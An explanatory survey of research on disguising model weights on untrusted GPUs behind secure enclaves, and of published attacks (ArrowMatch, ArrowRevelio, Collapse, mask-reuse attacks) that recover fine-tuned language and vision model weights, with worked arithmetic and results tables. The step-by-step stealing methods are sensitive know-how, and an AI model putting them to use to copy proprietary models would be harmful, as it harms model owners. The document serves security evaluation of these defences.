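A column of weights defines an arrow in a space with one dimension for each weight. Scaling a column changes the arrow's length and shuffling changes the column's place in the matrix, but neither changes the arrow's direction. (A negative multiplier would reverse the arrow, but an attacker could also check the opposite direction.) If fine-tuning barely changes the direction either, each disguised column still points almost the same way as the public column it started from.

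The usual measure of direction is cosine similarity. For two columns a and b,

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value, so it is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles.

Wang and colleagues measured this distance between victims' columns and public ones, using three models and four data sets. The angles in the last column of the table are calculated from their average distances.

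| Public column | Average cosine distance from the victim's column | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| The one it started from | 0.0006 | about 2° |
| The second closest | 0.7999 | about 78° |
| Another one at random | 0.9951 | about 90° |

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated arrows are nearly always close to perpendicular, so each column is easy to recognise by its direction.

The attack first compares each exposed column with every public column in the same layer and assigns it the position of the closest match. It then rescales the column to the length of its public counterpart. Finally, the attacker trains the network on the queried labels, which adjusts the lengths further.

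Suppose that two public columns are p₁ = (3, 4) and p₂ = (12, −5), with lengths 5 and 13. Fine-tuning has changed the first to (2.8, 4.2). The owner halves it and shuffles the matrix, and the attacker finds (1.4, 2.1) in an unknown position. Its length is √(1.4² + 2.1²) ≈ 2.524, so

similarity to p₁ = (1.4 × 3 + 2.1 × 4) / (2.524 × 5) = 12.6 / 12.62 ≈ 0.998

similarity to p₂ = (1.4 × 12 − 2.1 × 5) / (2.524 × 13) = 6.3 / 32.81 ≈ 0.192

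The column clearly belongs in the first position. The attacker multiplies it by 5 / 2.524 ≈ 1.98 and gets (2.77, 4.16), compared with the victim's (2.8, 4.2). The direction is exactly the same, and the length is only 1% too short. The attacker used the public model to find the column's position and approximate length, but the recovered weights still contain the results of the private training.

A layer with 768 columns has 768! possible orders, far too many to try. ArrowMatch needs only 768 × 768 comparisons, about as many as there are weights in the layer.

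An additive mask changes a weight vector's direction, so an attacker has to remove ShadowNet's masks before comparing directions. Wang and colleagues write only that an attacker can easily remove such extra operations or convert them into scaling and shuffling. Subtracting pairs, as in the benchmark, is an obvious way to remove the masks.

### Five schemes and twelve victims

Wang and colleagues reviewed eight published schemes and attacked five. They left out KV-Shield and CoreGuard because both use the same kind of shuffle as TransLinkGuard, which they did attack. They also left out GroupCover, which mixes columns together, because it puts too much work in the enclave.

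The experiments used four models: two small language models (BERT-Base and GPT2-Base), a larger one with 1.5 billion weights (GPT2-XL), and a vision transformer (ViT-Base). The language tasks included deciding whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). ViT-Base classified images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes.

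The attacker could query labels for less than 1% of the number of training examples, as in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker is a user who follows the deployment protocol while trying to copy the model, so the attack does not require tampering with the GPU's results.

The next table gives the range of the attacker's accuracy across the five schemes.

| Model and task | Black-box accuracy | ArrowMatch accuracy | No-shield accuracy |
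|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 51.92% | 98.01–98.56% | 98.84% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 44.08% | 86.77–89.89% | 92.76% |
| ViT-Base, Food101 | 36.25% | 81.83–85.56% | 91.49% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 56.48% | 82.73–83.58% | 83.91% |
| BERT-Base, QQP | 75.36% | 87.01–90.67% | 90.80% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 55.28% | 90.37–91.74% | 91.86% |
| BERT-Base, QNLI | 70.60% | 90.87–91.03% | 90.61% |
| GPT2-Base, MNLI | 42.64% | 73.29–81.15% | 81.15% |
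| GPT2-Base, QQP | 70.89% | 86.02–86.86% | 87.27% |
| GPT2-Base, SST-2 | 48.85% | 89.45–90.14% | 91.28% |
| GPT2-Base, QNLI | 46.66% | 85.08–85.76% | 86.69% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 66.97% | 94.72–95.18% | 94.95% |

The schemes differ little. The relative accuracies below are the published averages, and the shares are averages calculated from the individual results. "Naive copy" refers to an attacker who starts training from the disguised weights as they are.

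| Scheme | Disguise | Relative accuracy, naive copy | Relative accuracy, ArrowMatch | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | One multiplier per layer, with 20% of the weights in the enclave | 0.62 | 1.68 | 95% |
| TSQP | One multiplier, after training that pushes the victim away from the public model | 0.62 | 1.64 | 92% |
| TransLinkGuard | A different shuffle for each layer | 0.68 | 1.68 | 98% |
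| Tempo | Multipliers and a shuffle | 0.62 | 1.68 | 97% |
| ShadowNet | Multipliers, masks and a shuffle | 0.65 | 1.67 | 97% |
| No shield | None | – | 1.70 | 100% |

SOTER's published average ratio of 1.68 seems slightly too high, since its 12 accuracies give 1.66. The attacker recovered at least 80% of the gap in 58 of the 60 attacks. The other two, both against TSQP, recovered 75% and just under 80%.

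These schemes looked safe partly because the naive copies were worse than black-box copies. Shuffled or rescaled weights are a poor starting point for training. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier papers, including those on TransLinkGuard, TSQP and Tempo, commonly used the poor results of this naive attack as evidence that their disguises worked. ShadowNet's experiment with frozen filters has the same weakness.

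Of the five, only TSQP is designed to weaken the victim's resemblance to the public model. It penalises similarity during training, and Wang and colleagues searched for the strongest penalty that kept the victim accurate enough. This worked best for GPT2-Base on MNLI, where the copy reached 73.29%, almost eight points below the no-shield result, but it made little difference in most other cases. Wang and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model depends on the public model's general abilities and cannot move far from it without losing accuracy.

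The attacker found the correct position for at least 99.98% of the columns in ViT-Base and for all of them in BERT-Base and GPT2-Base. The final lengths were 98% to 99% correct for ViT-Base and at least 99.8% correct for the two language models. Wang and colleagues attribute the accuracy of the lengths to training on a few labels, but do not report how accurate the lengths were beforehand. The first estimate may already have been very good, because fine-tuning changed the weights so little.

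ViT-Base on CIFAR-100 and Food101 was the hardest to copy, with the attacker's results 2.9 to 9.7 percentage points below those with no shield. The attacker had undone almost all of the shuffle, so the shuffle can't be the reason. The owner trained ViT-Base with a much higher learning rate than the language models, and for ten passes through the data instead of three, so its lengths had probably changed more. These tasks also need a new final layer with 100 or 101 classes, which has no public counterpart and may be hard to learn from a few labels, as with DarkneTZ on CIFAR-100.

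The black-box baseline again looks too low. SST-2 and QNLI have only two possible answers, so GPT2-Base's scores of 48.85% and 46.66% are no better than random guessing. An attacker with a public GPT-2 and hundreds of labelled sentences should do better. A higher baseline would not make the disguises look more effective, though, because on the nine combinations with text, every copy made from TransLinkGuard, Tempo or ShadowNet came within 1.4 points of the no-shield result. These disguises therefore protected the models hardly better than leaving every weight exposed.

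The results were similar when the owner fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. Wang and colleagues tested three models with rank-16 adapters, using CIFAR-100 for ViT-Base and SST-2 for the two language models. The relative accuracies ranged from 1.66 to 1.70, compared with 1.75 for no shield. In this test the GPU held the fine-tuned weights in disguised form, whereas TEESlice's version for language models would have kept the adapters in the enclave.

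All of these tasks are classification, so none of the language models had to write text. The largest model was tested on only one task. Wang and colleagues expect the attack to work on other language models, and the method doesn't seem to depend on the task. But a model that generates text can make a mistake at every word, so slightly wrong lengths might harm a copy's output more in generation than in a choice between two labels.

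Other researchers have also found problems with these disguises. In *LoRO* (2025), Xiong, Sun and colleagues, several of whom had worked on TSQP, describe a statistical weakness in existing protection methods and a stealing attack that exploits it. *SLIM* (2026), by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes existing disguises as either secure but slow or fast but insecure. Wang and colleagues had responded to their own ArrowMatch attack with a defence, ArrowCloak, that also turns the arrows.

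### Victims with no public ancestor

Both attacks need the public model from which the owner fine-tuned the victim. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can identify it with existing fingerprinting methods. ArrowMatch could probably confirm the guess by itself, because most columns would have a match at a distance close to 0 only with the right public model.

The attack doesn't need victims as close to the public model as these were. It matches a column correctly as long as the column is closer to its own starting point than to any other public column. The average distance to the starting point was 0.0006, and the nearest other public column was about 0.8 away, so the first distance could grow several hundredfold before most matches failed. Longer fine-tuning on more data is therefore unlikely to stop the attack by itself, although it would make the first estimate of the lengths less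 accurate.

A model that the owner trained from scratch is a different matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simple disguises may be good enough in that case, but they did not test any. How well a scheme would hold up probably depends on its disguise:

- SOTER's multiplier gives the attacker only one unknown number to find for each exposed layer, and labels alone might be enough to fit it. The layers in the enclave would be harder to replace, because there would be no public weights to put in their place.
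- ShadowNet's masks would still come off, since subtracting pairs requires only that real weights vary less than masks. The attacker would then have the real filters, but with unknown multipliers and in an unknown order.
- TransLinkGuard's shuffle would leave every weight readable but in the wrong column. Trying all the orders is impossible, and it is an open question whether an attacker could learn the right one from a few hundred labels.

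Most owners cannot rely on this exception, because training a language model from scratch costs far more than fine-tuning one. A company could get a similar benefit by fine-tuning a base model it has never published. But an attacker can save the disguised weights from a device and run ArrowMatch on them if the company later releases the base model or someone leaks it. Changing the secret multipliers and shuffles on the device in the meantime would not protect the saved copy.

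## ArrowCloak and the attacks that followed

ArrowMatch works because scaling and shuffling do not change the direction of each column of weights. The paper that introduced the attack, by Wang and colleagues, also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes every column's direction before it reaches the GPU. ArrowCloak adds a mask to each column, as ShadowNet does, but keeps the mask inside the enclave. Within about a year, two outside groups published attacks that rebuild models protected by ArrowCloak.

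### One mask direction for a whole layer

To keep the masks cheap to remove, ArrowCloak gives all the columns multiples of the same one. The owner picks secret whole numbers k₁, …, kₙ and combines the layer's columns w₁, …, wₙ into one vector:

v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ

Each column then gets its own secret multiplier p and mask coefficient q:

disguised column = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Finally, the owner shuffles the columns. With D for the multipliers and Π for the shuffle, as before, the GPU holds

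exposed weights = (WD + vqᵀ)Π

Every column of the matrix vqᵀ is a multiple of v, so the matrix has rank one. The enclave undoes the disguise as before, but the masks now contribute only (Xv)qᵀ to the output, where X is the input. The enclave therefore has to calculate only one product of X and secret weights, Xv.

The earlier layer has columns (3, 1) and (2, 5), and its correct outputs for the input (1, 2) are 5 and 12. With k = (1, 2), the mask is v = (7, 11). Multiplying the columns by 2 and 0.5, then adding v to the first and subtracting it from the second, gives (13, 13) and (−6, −8.5). Without the shuffle, the GPU returns 39 and −23. The enclave calculates Xv = 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 = 29, subtracts 29 from the first output and adds it to the second, and gets 10 and 6. Dividing these by 2 and 0.5 gives 5 and 12.

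In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, removing the mask takes about 1,500 multiplications per word, compared with 589,824 for the layer itself. Wang and colleagues measured a much smaller saving on a machine with Intel SGX, where ArrowCloak reduced the total overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with shielding the whole model.

Later timings suggest why. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one attention block and one feed-forward block of BERT-Base under ArrowCloak. This took 923 milliseconds, including 390 to move data between the enclave and the GPU, 461 to restore the outputs, and only 6 for the GPU's calculations. Their prototype runs Python inside the enclave and sends data through sockets, so a better implementation would probably be faster.

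*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original security results. ArrowCloak stopped the attack it was built to stop, reducing ArrowMatch to near the black-box level, and the disguised columns were almost as far from their originals as random vectors would be.

### The argument from Learning with Errors

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights would be computationally hard. They appealed to Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which many cryptographic systems depend. In LWE, someone chooses a secret list of numbers s and publishes many pairs, each consisting of a random list a and the number

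b = (a · s + e) mod M

where e is a small random error and M is a fixed modulus. Without the errors, anyone could find s by solving linear equations. With them, cryptographers believe that the problem is hard for suitable choices of the numbers.

The modulus matters too, because least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to noisy data, can solve the version without one under mild conditions. Liu and colleagues cite Bootle and colleagues, who showed this in 2018.

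The link to ArrowCloak starts from a simple identity. Let U be the secret matrix that undoes the disguise. Then

public weights = exposed weights × U + (public weights − victim's weights)

This resembles LWE if we treat the public weights as b, the exposed weights as a, U as the secret, and the changes made by fine-tuning as the error. Wang and colleagues rounded all these quantities to whole numbers and concluded that finding U is an LWE problem.

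Liu and colleagues object that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve would have to show that any method of breaking ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Writing ArrowCloak in the form of LWE shows at most that a method for solving LWE could break ArrowCloak. Easy problems can also be written in that form, since ordinary linear equations are LWE with every error set to zero.

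The rounded equation doesn't balance either. The rounding multiplies every number by a constant, say 16, and takes the nearest whole number. The equation 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 then has 8 × 8 on one side and 4 on the other. The product is 64, which is 16 times too large, because both of its factors include the constant. Taking remainders doesn't correct this. A valid version would need to scale the product back down and account for the rounding errors.

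Even with the arithmetic repaired, ArrowCloak's numbers would not have the distribution that standard LWE requires. The public coefficients must be uniformly random and the errors independent of them, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the victim's weights. Wang and colleagues tested only whether the errors, taken alone, follow a bell curve and vary enough.

Liu and colleagues repeated those checks on six models. The errors varied enough in every layer, but they often did not follow a bell curve. After rounding, all 73 layers of a BERT-Base model passed the bell-curve test, compared with 39 of 48 in GPT-2 and one of 48 in a vision transformer. Two image generators failed it in every layer.

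Liu and colleagues acknowledge that showing a proof fails is not the same as carrying out an attack. Widely used ciphers such as AES have no such proof, and people trust them because years of attempts to break them have failed. Chiang, Zingg and colleagues had already questioned the argument in a preprint of 31 July 2026 that presents their own system, MOSAIC. According to Liu and colleagues, they point out in its appendix that an observer can tell the real outputs from those produced when fresh random noise replaces the fine-tuning changes. The appendix contains no method for recovering weights.

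### How ArrowRevelio removes the mask

Liu and colleagues did find such a method, which they call ArrowRevelio. The attacker needs the disguised weights and the exact public model that the owner fine-tuned. Unlike ArrowMatch, the attack needs no queries or labelled data.

The attack exploits the length of the mask v, which is a weighted sum of hundreds of columns and so is far longer than any one of them. The medians that Liu and colleagues report for BERT-Base imply that, in a layer with 768 columns, a typical mask is more than a hundred times as long as the scaled column it hides. The exposed columns therefore lie almost along a single line. A shorter mask would be harder to detect, but it would also change the columns' directions less.

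The attacker finds this line with a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that lists the directions in which a set of vectors varies, from the strongest to the weakest. After subtracting the average column, the attacker takes the strongest direction as an estimate of v's. If λ is the strength of the mask's contribution and δ bounds the strength of everything else, the angle θ between the estimate and the true direction satisfies

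sin²θ ≤ 2δ / λ

In the three models that Liu and colleagues measured, δ / λ was at most 0.00059 in any layer, which guarantees an angular error below 2°. The actual error never exceeded 0.032°. Under their assumptions, δ / λ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of columns, so the direction should be easier to find in wider layers.

The attacker then removes the component along this direction from every column, public and exposed. Suppose the mask points along the third axis. The public columns are (3, 4, 1) and (12, −5, 6), and fine-tuning has changed the first to (2.8, 4.2, 1.1). The owner halves it and adds a mask of (0, 0, 60), so the GPU holds (1.4, 2.1, 60.55).

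ArrowMatch would wrongly match the exposed column to the second public column, because their cosine similarity is 0.43, compared with 0.24 for the first. Deleting the third number leaves the columns from the ArrowMatch example, where (1.4, 2.1) clearly matches (3, 4).

With hundreds of columns, two exposed columns might have the same best match. ArrowRevelio therefore uses the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs public and exposed columns one to one in the way that maximizes total similarity.

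Last, the attacker estimates the multiplier and the amount of mask by least squares. In the example, they look for the p and b that bring

p × (3, 4, 1) + b × (0, 0, 1)

closest to (1.4, 2.1, 60.55). The answer is p = 0.504 and b ≈ 60.05. Subtracting the mask and dividing by p gives (2.78, 4.17, 1.00), compared with the victim's (2.8, 4.2, 1.1). The first two numbers retain the private training, apart from a small error in length. The third is just the public model's value, because the attacker cannot separate the private change in that direction from the mask. Losing one direction out of 768 does little harm.

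### What the attack recovered

Liu and colleagues used the secret-number distributions from ArrowCloak's released code. The table shows the four models whose task performance can be measured. Kvasir-SEG is a set of medical images in which the model has to outline polyps. Its scores measure how much the model's outline overlaps with the correct one.

| Model and task | Columns correctly placed | Victim's score | Copy's score | Agreement with the victim |
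|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, Kvasir-SEG | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The three classifiers differ from their victims by at most 1.59 percentage points in accuracy. The complete attack on BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds.

The bell-curve condition made no difference. BERT-Base passed the test in every layer and was still the most faithfully copied classifier. Liu and colleagues also built an artificial victim by adding bell-curve noise to a public vision transformer, and the attack correctly placed 99.91% of its columns.

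The evidence for image generators is weaker. The attack correctly placed all the columns in two fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1, one for jewellery and one for emoji. With the same prompts and random seeds, the copies' images showed the same main subjects as the victims' but often differed in accessories, backgrounds and outlines. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the images scored 0.61 for jewellery and 0.85 for emoji. Liu and colleagues do not give scores for the unmodified public model, so it is hard to judge how much of the private style the attacker recovered.

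It is also unclear how the attack handles a new classification layer, which has no public counterpart. Liu and colleagues count BERT-Base's classification layer among the protected layers in one test but not in another. If the owner disguises that layer, an attacker would presumably need either its random starting values or some labels.

The attack depends on having the right public model. Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 with a different public model of the same architecture, trained independently. The attack put only 0.09% of the columns in the right place, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%, about the level of guessing. The attacker could notice the mistake because the best match for each column was hardly better than the second best. It therefore remains unclear whether either this attack or ArrowMatch would work if the owner had never published the base model.

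As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have repeated these experiments. But Zhou and colleagues, at another university, broke ArrowCloak with a different attack, so the conclusion that it fails doesn't depend on a single team.

### More mask directions

An obvious repair is to use several mask directions. With r directions, each column's mask is its own mixture of r secret vectors, so the masks fill an r-dimensional space instead of a line. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base with SST-2, where each column is 768-dimensional. The table's last column gives the enclave's extra arithmetic as a share of what it would need to run all 72 protected layers itself. This share equals r / 512.

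| Mask directions | Columns correctly placed | Agreement with the victim | Extra work in the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker can estimate r from the singular values, which measure how strongly the columns vary in each direction. These values drop sharply after the last mask direction. Even at r = 512, they fell there by a factor of at least 95 in every layer. The attacker estimated r correctly for all 72 layers at every setting from 2 to 512.

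Agreement falls because, as in the worked example, the fit replaces the victim's values with public ones in every masked direction. At r = 512, two thirds of the directions contain no private training, and the copy agrees with the victim no more often than a coin toss would. At that point the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU, so the owner gains nothing from the partition. This comparison uses operation counts, and real running times could differ.

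The table probably overstates the protection, because this attacker used no labels. A thief with a few hundred labelled sentences could train the copy further, starting with private values in 256 directions and public ones in the remaining 512. Attackers facing the older schemes that hide part of the weights start from much the same position, and they usually succeeded in the 2024 benchmark. Liu and colleagues did not test this further training, and they tried the higher ranks on only one model and task.

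### A general form for lightweight disguises

Zhou and colleagues, in September 2026, asked whether some other combination of the known tricks could work. They reduce seven published schemes to four operations. Two of these are scaling (D) and shuffling (Π). The others are a low-rank mask (L), as in ArrowCloak, and a sparse mask (S), which changes only a small fraction of the weights. They prove that any cheap sequence of these operations has the form

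exposed weights = (W + S + L)DΠ

The proof works by rearranging the steps. Scaling a sparse mask gives another sparse mask, two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, and adding two low-rank masks gives a low-rank mask whose rank is at most the sum of their ranks. An owner who repeats the same tricks therefore changes only the secret numbers in this formula.

Magnitude and a similar scheme, NNSplitter, use only S. LoRO uses L, TransLinkGuard uses Π, and SOTER and TSQP use D. ArrowCloak combines L, D and Π. Zhou and colleagues call the full formula the security boundary of these schemes because each scheme is a special case of it.

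The term does not cover GroupCover or ShadowNet, because they do not fit the formula. Zhou and colleagues discuss them without attacking them. They suspect that the public model could help an attacker guess which columns GroupCover has mixed, since GroupCover groups columns by the distances between them.

The Collapse attack exploits the way some schemes regularly replace their secret numbers. Each replacement gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights. Against the full formula, the attacker needs at least four versions and must first work out which of their columns correspond.

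Suppose each version's mask has rank 2. The attacker takes 32 columns from each of two versions and counts how many independent directions the 64 columns span. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the count is 32 plus 2 for each mask, or 36. If one column differs, the count is 37. The attacker can match every column in one version to its counterpart in the other by swapping columns and counting again.

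The attacker then compares the matched versions to separate the changing low-rank masks from the constant weights. They match the resulting columns to the public model by direction, as in ArrowMatch. Entries that are unusually far from the public model's values probably contain a sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Finally, they train the copy on labelled data amounting to at most 1% of the training set.

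Zhou and colleagues tested BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. The accuracies below are averages over ten combinations of model and task, and the shares are calculated from those averages.

| Disguise | Copy made with Collapse | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 90.54% | 98% |
| LoRO | 90.63% | 98% |
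| TSQP | 90.53% | 98% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.59% | 98% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.33% | 97% |
| All four operations | 89.97% | 96% |
| No shield | 91.11% | 100% |
| Black-box baseline | 62.51% | 0% |

In all 60 attacks, the copy's accuracy was within three percentage points of the no-shield result. Each accuracy comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain such consistent results.

Xiong and colleagues, who designed LoRO, reported a stealing accuracy of 0.94 times the black-box level. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Collapse reached 1.45 times that level against LoRO, producing a copy almost as good as an unprotected model. The models and baselines may differ, but this result is hard to reconcile with the original claim.

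Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the secret numbers more often can weaken a lightweight disguise, because it gives the attacker more versions to compare. Changing them less often wouldn't protect ArrowCloak, though, since ArrowRevelio needs only one version.

### Mixing columns and rows

All these attacks assume that each exposed column comes from a single original column. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose two new operations that break this link.

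The first mixes the columns in pairs. Suppose the owner replaces the columns w₁ = (3, 1) and w₂ = (2, 5) with w₁ + w₂ = (5, 6) and 2w₁ + 3w₂ = (12, 17). For the input (1, 2), the GPU returns 17 and 46. The enclave calculates 3 × 17 − 46 = 5 and 46 − 2 × 17 = 12, which are the correct outputs. Recovering each output takes only a few operations because each exposed column combines two original ones.

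The second operation also mixes the rows. The enclave must mix the input in a matching way before sending it to the GPU so that the two changes cancel. When Zhou and colleagues added both operations to the general formula, the two BERT-Base blocks took 903 milliseconds, slightly less than under ArrowCloak.

Against this extended scheme, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.23% over nine combinations, or 1.00 times the black-box level. The ratio ranged from 0.78 for ViT-Base on CIFAR-100 and BERT-Base on MNLI to 1.31 for the smaller Qwen model on SST-2. A ratio below 1 does not mean extra protection, because an attacker can ignore the exposed weights and start from the public model. Counting every such result as 1 raises the average to about 1.06. The ratio of 1.31 is doubtful because the black-box copy scored 51.17% on a task with two possible answers and had evidently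 learned almost nothing.

The larger problem is that Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse without adapting it to the new operations, as they state. The scheme breaks the assumption the attack depends on, so the attack was likely to fail whether or not the scheme is secure. The earlier tests against naive copies had the same weakness.

An attack adapted to the column mixing alone seems possible. A layer with 768 columns has only 294,528 possible pairs, so an attacker could check which pair of public columns best explains each exposed one. Mixing the rows as well would make this search harder. No outside group appears to have tested either operation, and Zhou and colleagues leave attacks designed for these operations to future work.

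### MOSAIC's masked weights

MOSAIC also sends disguised weights to GPUs that the owner does not trust. According to a short notice on zkSecurity's news page, it runs language models with around 70 billion weights and bases its security on LWE and a related problem, Learning Parity with Noise. The notice also reports that MOSAIC's answers match those from ordinary 16-bit arithmetic on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A reader objects in a comment on that page that one benchmark is little evidence of how small errors build up over long outputs.

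One outside group has run MOSAIC's code and reports the results in *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system. The group used one trusted H200 data-centre GPU and needed three untrusted ones to hold MOSAIC's masked weights, which take up about 290 GB. For each generated token, roughly a short word, the untrusted GPUs took 479 milliseconds and the trusted side took 43.

Maverick generated text 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC with a single untrusted GPU. The comparison favours Maverick somewhat, because its times exclude mask preparation while MOSAIC's include it. The two systems also offer different guarantees. Even so, MOSAIC needs far more memory than a phone or an ordinary desktop computer has. The outside tests measured only speed and memory, and nobody but MOSAIC's designers appears to have examined whether it keeps the weights secret.

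## Reused masks and side channels

The protection claims for TEESlice and several related schemes depend on the enclave never reusing a mask and not leaking what it computes. An appendix to the 2024 benchmark paper records that reviewers questioned whether never reusing a mask is practical. Several worried that a heavily used device could run out of one-time pads, and that replacing them might add overhead the evaluation had not counted. The reviewers still recommended publication, because earlier systems used such pads and nobody had decisively shown them to be insecure or impractical.

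Zhang and colleagues replied that the enclave never reuses a mask, so the encryption is provably secure. They suggested that the enclave receive a batch of pads at set-up and request more from the model's owner when, for example, fewer than 5% remain. They said the amount was small but gave no figure.

### How much data the pads take up

The layer sizes allow a rough estimate. Each number the enclave sends to the GPU needs its own random number, and each number returned needs a precomputed correction equal to the mask's contribution to the output. A layer whose input has 64 channels of 32 × 32 values therefore uses 65,536 random numbers. The table applies this count to ResNet18, which is also TEESlice's backbone, using the usual version for images 32 pixels wide and leaving out the final classification layer.

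| Part of ResNet18 | Random numbers | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3,072 | 65,536 |
| Layers with 64 channels | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| Layers with 128 channels | 163,840 | 163,840 |
| Layers with 256 channels | 81,920 | 81,920 |
| Layers with 512 channels | 40,960 | 40,960 |
| Total | 551,936 | 614,400 |

At four bytes per number, the pads for one image take up about 4.7 MB, roughly 1,500 times the size of the image. After ten images, the device has used more pad numbers than the network has weights.

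The owner could roughly halve this by sharing a short secret seed with the enclave, which would generate the random numbers from it. The owner would then need to send only the corrections, about 2.5 MB per image. Someone who classifies 100 photographs a day would need 250 MB of new pads, which a phone could download overnight. A camera app that processes 30 images per second would need about 265 GB per hour.

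The enclave could also calculate the corrections itself while the device is idle, but it would have to run the backbone's linear layers on every mask, which is nearly all the work of full shielding. On Zhang and colleagues' test machine, the enclave alone processed 7.67 images per second with ResNet18, while TEESlice processed 47 to 65. A busy device would therefore use up masks six to nine times as fast as the enclave could prepare them. The published speeds apply only until the prepared masks run out, and in continuous use TEESlice would be no faster than a fully shielded model. The reviewers' concern seems justified for video, but much less so for occasional photographs.

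### What a repeated mask reveals

A device that runs out of masks can stop, slow down or reuse old ones. Suppose it reuses the mask (90, 40) from the earlier example, where the modulus is 101. The input (3, 5) becomes (93, 45), and a second input, (10, 7), becomes (100, 47). When the attacker subtracts the first masked input from the second, the mask cancels out and leaves (7, 2), the difference between the real inputs.

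Under TEESlice, the attacker can subtract the backbone's share of such a difference, as with unmasked traffic, which leaves the private slice's share. The earlier slice, with unknown weights a and b, returns 8 for the inputs (1, 2) and 9 for (3, 1). If both outputs carry the same mask, the attacker sees only that the second is 1 higher than the first, so 2a − b = 1. A third input under that mask, (2, 2), gives an output 2 higher than the first, so a = 2 and b = 3, the weights that the masks were meant to protect.

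### Masks mixed from a fixed stock

Some designs avoid repeating masks without needing a large supply of them. The enclave stores K secret noise vectors and their effects on a layer's output, and creates each mask by adding these vectors in random proportions. Because the layer is linear, adding the stored effects in the same proportions gives the correction for that mask. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that an attacker can break this scheme even though the masks are all different.

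Reusing masks is appealing because it is much faster. They tested this by applying TransLinkGuard, the scheme that shuffles each layer's weights, to LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The enclave took more than 70 milliseconds per layer to calculate the effect of a fresh mask, or over two seconds per token for all 32 layers. With ten stored vectors, it took 0.23 milliseconds per layer. For a 128-token prompt, the first word of the answer appeared after 187 seconds with fresh masks and after 3.61 seconds with the stored ones.

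Saini and colleagues compare only these two methods, but the owner could also send fresh pads, as Zhang and colleagues propose. For this model, that would take about 2.4 MB per token, or 1.2 GB for an answer of 500 tokens.

The shortcut fails because all the masks lie in the small space that the K stored vectors span. Suppose K is 1 and every mask, after the secret shuffle, is a multiple of (1, 2, 4). The attacker first gives the enclave an input of zeros, so the GPU receives only the mask, perhaps (3, 6, 12). The attacker then sends a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and the GPU receives (2, 4, 9). Subtracting 1 from the third number gives (2, 4, 8), which is a multiple of the first mask. Subtracting 1 from either of the other numbers doesn't give a multiple, so the shuffle must have moved the first position to the third.

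The real attack works the same way. The attacker collects slightly more than K masks, builds a filter that removes everything in their directions, and tests each position in turn. An attacker who doesn't know K can keep collecting masks until no new direction appears. The table gives the results for K = 10.

| Model | Calls to the enclave's masking step | Time to recover one layer's shuffle |
|---|---|---|
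| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At 6.2 minutes per layer, the attack would take about 3.3 hours to recover all 32 layers of the smallest model. It always failed with fewer than K masks and always succeeded once the attacker had enough to cover all K directions. Storing more vectors, or mixing a random selection of them each time, only delayed the attack. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave.

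This attack needs neither labels nor a public model, so it also threatens models trained from scratch, which ArrowMatch can't attack. But the attacker has to feed the enclave false intermediate values, such as all zeros, and an enclave that checked the GPU's work might detect them. Saini and colleagues also attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard, to which they had added the stored noise. They argue that the scheme would need this shortcut for large models, so the result applies to a likely way of building TransLinkGuard but not necessarily to the published design.

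SOTER and TSQP do use a fixed stock, but only for the hidden test inputs that check the GPU. Each test is a mixture of ten fixed inputs. The attacker records two separate sets of traffic and looks for directions common to both. Those directions identify the tests, so the attacker can return correct results for them and false results for everything else. This defeats the check but doesn't reveal any weights. Saini and colleagues simulated the real inputs with random numbers from a bell curve. Inputs from a real network have more in common with one another, which might make the tests harder to isolate.

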